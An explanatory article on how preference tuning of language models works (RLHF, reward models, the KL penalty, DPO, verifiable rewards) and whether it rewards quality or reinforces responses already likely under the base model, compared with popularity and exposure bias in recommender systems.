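# Do preference-tuned language models learn quality, or reinforce what was already frequent?

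## How preference tuning works

Preference tuning is a stage in training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It starts with a model that already writes fluent text. A judge compares two responses to the same request and marks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the better one. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method from Atari games in 2017 to language models in 2019 and then to ChatGPT, whose makers credited it in their launch announcement.

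The comparisons might teach a model which responses are good. They might also, at least in part, reinforce tendencies the model had before tuning. Distinguishing these effects requires some technical tools, most of them simple.

### Base models and the probability of a response

Preference tuning starts with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

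A base model continues the text it is given, which doesn't always produce an answer. Given a question about the capital of France, it might continue with a question about the capital of Germany, since lists of questions are common in its training data. Lambert also gives a real example, in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly supplied George W. Bush, but instead of stopping there as an assistant would, it went on to mention an internet gambling law, a plant-breeding treaty and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday.

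Since the model gives each token a probability in light of everything before it, it also gives one to any complete response. The rule is multiplication:

P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … and so on to the last token.

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. None of these can exceed one, so each extra token lowers the product or leaves it unchanged. Long responses therefore have tiny probabilities, even when they read naturally. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum of numbers that are zero or negative, so extra tokens still can't raise the total and usually lower it. Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the per-token average, which an extra token lowers only if it is less predictable than the previous tokens were on average.

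Which of two responses counts as more likely can depend on whether we measure total probability or average log-probability per token. Suppose one response has five tokens, each with probability 0.3, and another has twenty tokens, each with probability 0.6. The short response has a total probability of about 0.0024 and the long one about 0.00004, so the short one is some 66 times as likely. But the average log-probability per token is −1.20 for the short response and −0.51 for the long one, so the long one is more predictable per token. A claim that tuning favours "likely" responses is therefore ambiguous without a stated measure.

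### One prompt through the pipeline

Before anyone compares answers, developers usually fine-tune the base model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the standard early account, describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and trained on about 13,000 prompts at this step. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but on different text. The resulting model responds to a request instead of extending it. Developers keep a frozen copy as the reference model, written π_ref, and measure how far later training moves the model from it.

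Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* includes two responses to a prompt for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in regular couplets and ends with the ocean growing in the goldfish's heart. The other rhymes less strictly and plays on the fish's three-second memory. The lecture's poems came from two different chatbots. In the standard pipeline, the fine-tuned model would write both, sampling tokens separately for each, but the judging works the same way. Developers turn to preferences for tasks like this, which have no correct answer.

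A labeller picks the better of two responses. That response is conventionally called "chosen" and the other "rejected". These labels only rank the two responses against each other, and Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that both may be right or both wrong. The choice also gives no direct information about a third response that the model never wrote.

In practice, labellers may do more than pick the better of two responses. Ouyang and colleagues had them rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Other teams ask how much better one response is, on a scale of five or eight points, but mostly use only which response was preferred. Labellers also disagree. Those who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

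The labeller can be a language model, and the responses can come from models other than the one being trained. Lambert reports that most popular datasets for open models now use a strong language model as the judge. Two recent open projects, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, used model size instead of a judgement of the text to label responses. They took the chosen responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model of the same family.

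### From choices to a score

Comparisons cover only poems already written, so developers fit a reward model to score new ones. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, with a small layer that has one output. The reward model therefore starts with nearly all the weights of a text predictor.

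The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and σ converts the difference between them into a probability. If the couplets score 1.5 and the looser poem 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a labeller will pick the couplets about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. A reward therefore has no absolute meaning, so comparing rewards across unrelated prompts is risky.

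Fitting adjusts the reward model's weights so that it assigns high probability to the labellers' choices. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked the couplets and 1.31 if the labeller picked the other poem, so the less probable choice changes the weights more.

The formula assumes that one number per response can account for people's choices. Lambert is sceptical, noting that preferences shift with framing and over time and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The number also has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste. The loss takes into account which response a labeller chose but not why, so any feature of the text that helps predict the choices can raise the reward, whether that feature is accuracy or familiar phrasing.

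### Tuning against the score

In the last step, the fine-tuned model writes responses to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of tokens that led to high scores. No labeller takes part in this step.

Chasing the score alone would be a mistake, because the reward model is only a stand-in for the labellers and learned from a limited range of text. The usual objective therefore has two parts:

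maximise (expected reward) − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

π_θ is the model in training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. In this case it is the average, over responses that the tuned model writes, of log(π_θ(response) / π_ref(response)). It is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as the tuned model puts its weight on responses that the reference model found less probable.

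The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. At zero, only the reward counts. At a very high value, the model hardly changes, whatever the rewards are. For example, if the tuned model gives one of the goldfish poems ten times its old probability, the poem's net reward falls by 0.23 when β is 0.1 and by 2.3 when β is 1, because the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3. The penalty depends on how much the poem's probability has changed, not on how rare the poem is, so a poem that the reference model almost never writes incurs no penalty unless tuning makes it more common.

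*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Neither reason requires the reference model's probabilities to be a good guide to quality, but those probabilities are part of the objective and remain as a factor in its exact solution.

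### Doing without the reward model, or without the labeller

The same paper by Rafailov and colleagues introduced a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs themselves. There is no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In the Bradley–Terry formula, DPO replaces the reward of a response with β × log(π_θ(response) / π_ref(response)), in other words with how much the tuned model has raised that response's probability, scaled by β. The loss for a pair becomes

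−log σ( β log[π_θ(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π_θ(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] ).

When training begins, the two models are normally identical, so both ratios are one and the predicted chance of the labeller's choice is one half. If the tuned model then doubles the probability of the chosen poem and halves that of the rejected one, with β at 0.1, the prediction rises to 0.53. Further training widens the gap between the ratios. The loss depends only on this gap, so the chosen response need not become more probable in absolute terms.

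Standard DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so the total depends on the response's length. A variant called SimPO uses the per-token average instead. Lambert describes this as a minor change to the method, and the edit to the formula is small, but it changes which measure of likelihood is used.

When a task has a right answer, a program can replace both the labeller and the reward model. The program compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly published training recipe, named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The rest of the method can stay the same. For example, *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, writes the objective as a reward of 0 or 1, minus β times the same KL term.

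Checkers take little compute and return the same result every time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, judges them hard to game as long as the check matches the real goal. They can't determine which goldfish poem is better. For open-ended work like this, developers have also begun to use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model marks one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends strongly on how good the marking model is. Developers freely combine these methods. For example, the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used both verifiable rewards and reward models fitted to preferences.

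### Four places where frequency could enter

How far, then, does the reward at the end of all this track quality, meaning how good a response is for its purpose, judged independently of how probable it is? And how far does it track the probability that the response already had under the base model? Frequency could get in at four separate places:

- The labels: shown two equally good poems, a labeller might lean towards the one that sounds more familiar.
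- The reward model: built from a text predictor and fitted to a limited number of pairs, it might score likely text higher than the labels justify.
- The objective: the KL penalty ties the tuned model to the reference model's probabilities, even if the labels and the reward model are faultless.
- The sampling: a superb poem that the model almost never writes will almost never reach a labeller or a reward model, so nothing can reinforce it.

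Recommender systems learn from clicks on items they selected, and have long had related problems, known as popularity bias and exposure bias. In language models, four possible sources of bias need separate evidence: the model's samples, the labels, the reward model and the KL penalty. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For example, better labellers don't change what the model samples. A perfect checker removes the need for labels and a reward model, but it can still reward only the responses that the model writes, and any KL penalty still pulls the model towards the reference model.

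## What "good" and "frequent" mean, and how to tell them apart

Preference tuning might reward responses for being good, frequent, or both. But "good" and "frequent" each have several meanings, and evidence about one meaning may not apply to another.

### Four meanings of "frequent"

A response can be frequent in at least four ways:

- It is common in the pretraining text, meaning the web pages, books and code from which the base model learned.
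- It is probable under the base model, given the prompt.
- It is common in the preference dataset, among the responses that labellers compared.
- Most people favour it.

These often coincide, but not always. A base model can give a fairly high probability to a sentence nobody has written before, and a very low one to a famous sentence that doesn't fit the prompt. Openings such as "I'd be happy to help" are rare in books but common in preference datasets, because chatbots wrote many of the responses. An old joke may be common on the web even though most people are tired of it. A minority opinion may be common online if the people who hold it post a lot.

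A tuned model's output can also differ from the pretraining text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted the names of US states in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text, and found that New York appeared most often. But when they repeatedly asked a chat model to name a state, about 95% of its answers were California.

For preference tuning, probability under the model matters most. The KL penalty depends on the reference model's probabilities, and researchers use base-model likelihood to measure typicality bias, a labeller's tendency to prefer the more likely of two equally good responses. It makes sense to use "likely" only for probability under the model.

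### Three meanings of "good"

Sometimes "good" means correct in a way that a program can check. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) had a model write 32 attempted proofs of each theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, however unusual the proof is. Some proofs passed even though the model had given them some of the lowest probabilities among the 32.

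The reverse also happens. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports a test in which two models decoded sentences written in rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. Both did worse when the correct answer was an improbable sentence. When a small change would turn the correct answer into a more probable sentence, both models wrote the probable, wrong version more often than the right one.

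"Good" can also mean useful to the person asking. *Group Preference Collapse in Personalized Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that should learn one user's tastes but sometimes give the population's favourite instead. In a test where preferences depended on the weather, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.37 on the paper's measure of this error, and the paper's method scored 0.15.

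A third meaning of "good" is average approval, which is roughly what most preference datasets capture. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests, and the raters often disagreed. A middling average might come from 25 lukewarm raters, or from some who loved the response and others who hated it.

Average approval overlaps with the last meaning of "frequent". If a good response is just one that people approve of, popularity isn't a rival explanation for its reward. But average approval and popularity aren't quite the same. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer response A and 40 strongly prefer response B. B may have the higher average rating, but A wins most of the pairwise comparisons, and a reward model fitted to those choices will favour A.

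### When likely answers are right

Tuning can reward quality and likelihood at once. Base models learn from mostly sensible text, so they give many good answers a high probability. Rewarding likelihood alone can therefore improve a model, at least for a while.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested several such rewards. Some were given for confidence and others for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers, and none used the correct answers. Accuracy rose and then collapsed with every method. They argue that all these rewards cause sharpening, which moves probability towards responses that the model already ranked high. This helps if the model's initial confidence matches correctness.

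*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) supports that explanation by comparing three kinds of training label: true answers, majority answers, and majority answers with the wrong ones removed. Training on all the majority answers helped at first, but performance then fell quickly. Removing the wrong ones kept performance stable. A gain in accuracy after tuning is weak evidence that the reward measures quality, because rewarding frequency can produce the same gain.

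In *When are likely answers right?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zenn and Geiping (2026) compared the log-probability of whole responses with whether they were correct. They tested base and tuned Qwen and Olmo models with up to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks, using up to 500 prompts from each. They also tested eight decoding methods, which are ways of choosing tokens from a model's probabilities.

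Across different questions, more probable answers were often more likely to be correct. The researchers sorted answers into ten groups by log-probability and compared the groups' accuracy. For the base model Qwen3-8B, the correlation was nearly perfect on MATH500, a set of maths problems. It was weaker but still positive on tests of science, medicine, general knowledge and coding. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the correlation was negative for base models and slightly positive for tuned ones. Grouping makes these correlations look stronger than they would for single answers, but the pattern was similar without it.

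The link was also stronger where models were more accurate, with a correlation between accuracy and link strength of 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for tuned ones. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* reports something similar for 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions. Wrong answers had lower probabilities in the models that did well on the task.

Among 32 answers to the same question, the link mostly disappeared, with correlations centred on zero and a positive average only on MATH500. When Zenn and Geiping combined answers by vote, giving more weight to the probable ones often did worse than counting them equally. The link probably differs across and within questions because questions vary in difficulty. A model tends to be both confident and right on easy questions, which creates a link across questions even if likelihood doesn't help pick out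 the best answer to any one of them.

Preference tuning compares responses to the same prompt, so the weaker result is the more relevant one. But the 32 answers were sampled at low temperature, which favours probable tokens, so they may all have been fairly likely. A sample that included garbled text might well show a stronger link.

Changing the decoding method didn't reliably help either. Adjusting a method's settings almost always made responses more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method consistently beat simple low-temperature sampling across benchmarks.

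For open-ended text, the most probable response may not be a good one. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) found that people tended to rate text higher when it was about as predictable as ordinary human writing than when it was much more or much less predictable.

### Two ways to separate them

One test compares two equally good responses to the same prompt, one more likely than the other. If labellers or a reward model systematically favour the more likely one, they reward likelihood itself.

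The other test holds likelihood fixed and varies quality. It compares a right answer and a wrong one that have the same probability under the base model, ideally with the same length so that their total and average per-token log-probabilities both match. If the right answer gets more reward, likelihood can't explain the difference. Repeated sampling should produce many such pairs, because likelihood only weakly predicts correctness among answers to the same prompt.

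The same reward can respond to both. Zhang and colleagues express this possibility in an equation:

r = r_true + α × log π_ref(response) + noise.

Here r_true is the response's actual quality, and α is the extra reward for being likely. The fixed-quality test checks whether α is above zero, and the fixed-likelihood test checks whether r rises with r_true.

The stage of the pipeline at which researchers apply a test also matters. In the theorem-proving experiment by He, Fried and Welleck, every correct proof earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor likely proofs. Even so, training tended to raise the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, and almost never raised that of the rarest ones. Sampling may explain part of this. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) points out that a kind of solution that appears eight times in a batch gets eight times the total credit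 of one that appears once, although each copy earns the same amount. A fixed-quality test on the tuned model alone would detect the bias but wrongly suggest that the reward caused it.

### Confounding

Outside formal proofs, holding quality fixed is hard. The main danger is confounding, where some other feature affects both likelihood and the labellers' choices.

Suppose researchers collect 100 pairs of equally correct explanations. In 60 pairs, the more likely explanation is clearer. In 20, the less likely one is clearer, and in the other 20, the two are equally clear. The labellers care only about clarity and toss a coin when there is a tie. On average, they will choose the more likely explanation 70 times out of 100, even though they have no preference for likely text.

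Matching the pairs on clarity as well would bring the figure back to 50. But the responses could still differ in tone, completeness, relevance or length, and no one can list every quality to match on. The main evidence for typicality bias has this weakness. Zhang and colleagues matched pairs on rated correctness and found that raters thought the more likely response was more helpful.

Matching responses by their ratings can also hide a bias. Familiar, fluent text tends to seem more truthful, so raters may overrate its correctness. If they do, an unfamiliar response with the same rating as a familiar one may be more accurate, and a fair labeller should prefer it. Labellers who showed no preference would then be biased towards the familiar response.

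A cleaner design would reword a single response to make its wording more or less likely without changing its meaning, then check that independent readers find the versions equally good. This would remove many differences between the responses, though rewording can itself make a text clearer or more pleasant to read.

Correlations can change sign depending on how researchers group the data. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024), Tan, Valvoda and colleagues sampled 50,000 responses from a tuned Llama 2 model, using 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. They compared each response's likelihood under the untuned model with its score from a reward model. The correlation was +0.38 across individual responses and −0.93 across the averages of large batches.

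The reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, follows from the training objective. In an ideally tuned model, a response's log-probability equals its log-probability before tuning, plus its reward divided by β, plus a constant. The average of this sum over a large batch settles near a fixed value, so a batch with a higher average reward must have a lower average log-probability before tuning. The −0.93 can therefore arise without labellers or the reward model disliking likely text, and the +0.38 doesn't mean that they reward it, because likely responses may also be better.

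### When many answers are equally good

A request for a joke, story or metaphor has no single right answer, and many answers may be about equally good. Even a slight preference for likely text can then determine which of them a tuned model produces.

Under the equation above, if all the responses have the same true quality, Zhang and colleagues show that the ideal result of tuning is

π*(response) ∝ π_ref(response)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

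Imagine 91 equally funny jokes about coffee. The reference model gives one cliché a probability of 10%, and each of the other 90 jokes 1%. With β at 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| α | How often labellers pick the cliché over another joke | γ | Cliché's share after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 2 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 3 | 92% |

A preference so slight that labellers might not notice it is enough to make the cliché dominate. Halving β has the same effect on γ as doubling α. These figures are for perfect optimisation, and real training may stop well short of it.

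A real difference in quality can outweigh the bias, which matters most when the candidates are nearly equal in quality. If one of the rarer jokes deserved a reward 0.5 higher than the rest, then with α at 0.1 that joke would make up 44% of the output and the cliché 30%.

With α at zero, the cliché is still ten times as common as any other joke, because tuning has preserved the reference model's skew toward it without increasing that skew. So a cliché's frequency in a tuned model doesn't by itself show that tuning rewarded it. For example, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. To tell whether tuning contributed, we would need to know how often the corresponding base models made the same comparison.

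Other quirks in a reward can also decide between responses of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models' scores matched average human ratings less well when the responses were of similar quality. Part of that drop is unsurprising, since correlations usually weaken when one quantity barely varies. If a reward model happens to score puns slightly higher, tuning can make puns dominate the output, even if the base model rarely made them. Loss of variety therefore isn't evidence of a preference for likely text unless the base model already favoured the jokes that became dominant.

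## How recommender systems mistake popularity for quality

Recommender systems choose which films, songs or products to show people, then learn from what people click, buy or rate. An item can get many clicks because people like it or because many people saw it, and the number of clicks alone isn't enough to tell which. Researchers have therefore worked for years on separating popularity from quality, and have developed corrections with known strengths and failures.

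Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour already popular items more than users' preferences justify. Exposure bias is the distortion that arises because users give feedback only on items they saw. A feedback loop is a cycle in which the system's choices shape the data it next trains on.

### The Music Lab experiment

Popularity can diverge from quality even without a recommender, as Salganik, Dodds and Watts showed in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website, the Music Lab, with 48 songs by unknown bands. Across two experiments, 14,341 visitors, mostly from a website popular with teenagers, could listen to, rate and download the songs.

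In each experiment, an independent group of about 1,400 randomly chosen visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads, so the worlds were in effect eight separate runs of the same market. The independent group showed how much people liked each song when they couldn't see anyone else's choices.

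Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Which songs became hits also varied more between worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Since the worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, quality can't explain why a song succeeded in one and failed in another.

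In the first experiment, songs appeared in random order. In the second, each world listed its songs from most to least downloaded, and both inequality and unpredictability rose. A place at the top showed that a song was popular but also made it easier to find, so imitation and exposure could both have contributed. The median visitor listened to only one song, so position would have mattered a good deal. The share of visitors who were female also rose from 36% in the first experiment to 74% in the second, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that this had much effect.

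"Quality" in this experiment means a song's share of downloads among people who chose independently. This is a form of average approval and doesn't measure any other kind of musical merit. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, showed the songs' true popularity in inverted order. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

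### Ratings that are missing for a reason

A working recommender has no independent group to check against. It has a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item, and most of the cells are empty. The ratings it does have are not a random sample, because people mostly watch films they expect to like, and the system mostly shows films it predicts they will like. Statisticians call the absent ratings "missing not at random", meaning that the chance of observing a rating depends on what the rating would be.

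These gaps can make a bad recommender look good. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) used a public dataset to fill in a complete table of film ratings, then hid about 95% of it, removing low ratings more often than high ones. They compared two artificial predictors. One gave five stars to some films that users would have given one star. The other made the same number of mistakes, but on films that users would have given four.

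On the full table, the predictor with the one-star mistakes had an average error of 0.102 stars, compared with 0.026 for the other predictor. On the visible ratings alone, their errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictor looked far better. This happened because most of the one-star ratings, where it made its mistakes, were missing from the visible data.

Clicks are also hard to interpret, because a user who didn't click on a film may have disliked it or never been shown it. If a model treats every missing click as a dislike, it learns the chance that the system shows the film multiplied by the chance that the user likes it. Films that the system already shows widely then get high scores, whatever their quality.

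### Inverse propensity weighting

A hypothetical service with 1,000 users shows film A to 900 of them, and 450 like it. It shows film B to 50, and 40 like it. Film A has over eleven times as many likes, but half of its viewers liked it, compared with four-fifths of film B's.

Inverse propensity weighting divides each like by its propensity, in this case the probability that the service showed the film to that user. If the service chose viewers at random, the propensity is 0.9 for film A and 0.05 for film B. Each like for A counts as about 1.11, and each like for B counts as 20:

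- Film A: 450 / 0.9 = 500
- Film B: 40 / 0.05 = 800

These totals estimate how many of the 1,000 users would like each film if everyone saw it.

To see why this works, let Y_u be 1 if user u would like the film and 0 otherwise. Let O_u be 1 if the service shows the film to that user, which happens with probability p_u. The estimate is the sum of O_u × Y_u / p_u over all users. Since only the exposure is random, the expected value of one user's term is

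E[O_u × Y_u / p_u] = p_u × Y_u / p_u = Y_u.

A fan with a 5% chance of seeing the film counts as 20 fans if they see it and as zero if they don't, which averages to one. Adding up these counts for all users therefore gives the true number of fans on average, which makes the estimate unbiased. Schnabel and colleagues give the same proof for a range of measures of a recommender's accuracy.

The proof has two conditions. Every propensity must be above zero, at least for the people who would like the film. If the service never shows a film to some of its fans, their terms are always zero, and no weight can bring them back. (A poem that a language model never writes has the same problem.)

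The propensities must also be right, and an average across users isn't enough. Suppose only 200 of the 1,000 users are fans of film B, and the service shows it to each fan with probability 0.2 and to everyone else with probability 0.0125. On average it will show the film to 50 people, 40 of whom like it, as before. Dividing the 40 likes by the fans' propensity of 0.2 gives the correct number of fans, 200, but dividing by the overall rate of 0.05 gives 800. We therefore can't tell from the counts alone whether the film is widely loved or is a niche film shown mostly to its fans.

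A service knows the propensities if it randomises its recommendations. Otherwise it has to estimate them, often using a small random sample. Schnabel and colleagues trained a model on over 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen for themselves, then tested it on users' ratings of randomly chosen songs. They used 5% of the random ratings to estimate the propensities, and weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. On a smaller dataset of coat ratings, where they estimated propensities from facts about the shoppers and the coats, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09.

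Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) applied the idea to search results in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*. People click on high-ranked results partly because they never look further down, so the propensity is the chance that a user looks at a given rank. To estimate it on a live search engine for scientific articles, the team spent a week swapping the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. They compared how often people clicked on the former top result in each position. Any systematic difference had to come from the position, because the result's relevance hadn't changed.

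In their simulations, the weighted method kept improving as clicks accumulated and approached the accuracy of a method trained on complete, noise-free relevance ratings. The unweighted method barely improved, since more data reduces random error but not bias. On small datasets, though, the unweighted method did better, because weighting increases random error.

### The cost of large weights

One extra like adds about 1 to film A's estimate and 20 to film B's. If the service decides independently for each user whether to show a film, the variance of the estimate is

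L × (1 − p) / p,

where L is the number of people who would like the film and p is the propensity. If the true numbers are 500 and 800, the standard deviation is about 7 for film A and 123 for film B. The correction is therefore least reliable for rarely shown films, which are the ones that need it most.

Researchers have several ways to reduce this error. Here is what they do for film B, assuming that 800 people really would like it:

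| Method | Estimate from the 50 viewers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 800 | 123 |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 400 | 62 |
| Self-normalising | 800 | about 55 |
| Doubly robust, with a prediction of 70% | 800 | 57 |

Clipping sets a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.1, each like for film B counts as 10 instead of 20. This halves the random error, but it also halves the estimate, which falls below film A's 500 and makes the ranking wrong again. A lower minimum can still help. Joachims and colleagues found that clipping improved results on small datasets, and that overestimating small propensities did less harm than underestimating them.

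Self-normalising divides the weighted likes by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of users. Suppose that, by chance, the service shows film B to 60 people and 48 like it. With a weight of 20 each, plain weighting estimates that 960 people would like the film. Self-normalising gives (48 × 20) / (60 × 20), or 80%, which is 800 people. It corrects for chance in how many people saw the film, but not in which people saw it. It also introduces a small bias. In the film-rating experiment by Schnabel and colleagues, self-normalising reduced the spread of estimates of rating error but not of ranking quality.

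The doubly robust estimator starts with a prediction for everyone and uses the observed feedback to correct it. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, developed it for choices such as which advertisement to show. In the notation above, with q_u as the predicted chance that user u likes the film, the estimate is the sum over all users of

q_u + O_u × (Y_u − q_u) / p_u.

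Suppose a model predicts that 70% of users will like film B, for a total of 700 likes. It predicted 35 likes among the 50 viewers, but 40 of them liked the film. Dividing the extra 5 likes by 0.05 adds 100 to the estimate, bringing it to 800. Weighting now applies only to the prediction's errors, so if the prediction is decent, the large weights have less error to magnify.

The name refers to protection against two kinds of mistake. If the service wrongly assumes that the propensity is 0.1, a correct prediction of 80% still gives 800, because there is nothing to correct. If the propensity is right, even a poor prediction gives 800 on average. When both are wrong, the bias is the average product of the two errors. For example, a prediction of 70% and a propensity of 0.1 give an estimate of 750, which is closer to 800 than the 700 from the prediction alone or the 400 from weighting alone.

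Dudík and colleagues tested the method on nine classification datasets, revealing the outcome of only one randomly chosen label per example. The doubly robust estimates were unbiased, like those from plain weighting, and varied less. Because the researchers knew the exact propensities, the test is stronger evidence that the method reduces variance than that it protects against wrong propensities.

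### When recommendations shape the next round of data

The data so far have come from a single round of recommendations, but real systems retrain regularly on clicks that their earlier recommendations helped produce.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users. Because they set the users' true preferences, they could compare each recommender with an ideal one that knew what every user would enjoy. When the recommenders trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal, but only temporarily. When the recommenders retrained at every step, the choices stayed more alike for every system except one that recommended at random. The added similarity brought users no extra benefit, and those who benefited least tended to have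 the most homogenised choices. In a preliminary test, weighting the data increased users' benefit and reduced the excess similarity.

*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) started with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, simulated users accepted some of the recommended films, and the recommenders were then retrained on the enlarged data. The average popularity of the recommended films rose with all three algorithms tested. Women had supplied about a quarter of the ratings, and their profiles moved further from their starting point than men's did.

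If recommended films are on average θ more popular than those in the data, adding K of them to D existing ratings raises the data's average popularity by Kθ / (D + K), and the next round starts from that higher level. But the simulated users chose films only by their position in the list, whereas real users can turn down a popular film that doesn't suit them, which might slow the loop. The profiles record what people accepted, so the experiment also doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed.

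*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models users whose tastes change. A simulated user's interest in an item rises after a click and falls when the user ignores it. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, interest in an item that keeps appearing will eventually drift arbitrarily far from where it began. They then simulated five recommenders, and all except the random one quickly narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with clicks.

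In this model, a recommender that knew the user's interests perfectly caused faster drift than two standard methods that had to learn them by trial and error. Random exploration can slow the drift, but it can also speed it up by revealing which items are the most self-reinforcing. Steadily adding new items can prevent drift, because the system then never has to show any one item indefinitely. These results depend on the assumption that exposure changes interest in this way, which the simulation doesn't test.

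Dissatisfied users can also leave. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a majority group and a niche group whose members visit more often when the recommendations suit them and less often when they don't. The recommender adapts quickly to whoever visits. If the groups look similar enough to the recommender, the system moves towards losing the niche group altogether once the majority's share of users passes a threshold. The more alike the groups look, the lower the threshold. Once the niche users have gone, there is no feedback from them to reweight.

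Shashidhar and colleagues also fitted their model to about 410 million interactions from a commercial music platform. Users with niche tastes left at disproportionately high rates, as the model predicts, although they might have had other reasons to leave. In their experiments, balancing the recommender's accuracy across the two groups reduced the bias.

### Removing popularity from the score

Exposure records are often incomplete, so some methods estimate an item's propensity from its popularity. This can remove differences in quality along with the effect of exposure. If we divided each film's likes by a propensity proportional to those same likes, films A and B would get identical scores even though they differ in quality.

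Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Reasoning for Eliminating Popularity Bias in Recommender System*, object that such weighting is hard to tune and penalises popular items even for users whom they suit. Their method, MACR, tries to isolate the part of a score that comes from popularity alone. During training, it predicts interactions with a product of three terms:

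score = match × item factor × user factor.

The match term measures how well the item suits the user. The item factor is higher for popular items, and the user factor is higher for people who click on many things. When making recommendations, MACR subtracts the score that the item would get if the match were fixed at a constant c, which leaves

(match − c) × item factor × user factor.

Suppose a hit has a match of 2 and an item factor of 0.9, while an obscure film has a match of 3 and an item factor of 0.5. The user factor is the same for both, so we can ignore it. The hit initially ranks higher, with a score of 1.8 to the obscure film's 1.5. Subtracting a c of 1 from each match puts the obscure film ahead, 1.0 to 0.9. Popularity still has some influence because the item factor remains in the formula, so if two films have the same match above c, the more popular one ranks higher.

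Wei and colleagues report good results on five datasets, though they tested on interactions sampled evenly across items, so that obscure items counted as much as popular ones. This is a sensible way to check whether a model has learned more than popularity, but it favours methods that demote popular items and can't show whether users would be happier.

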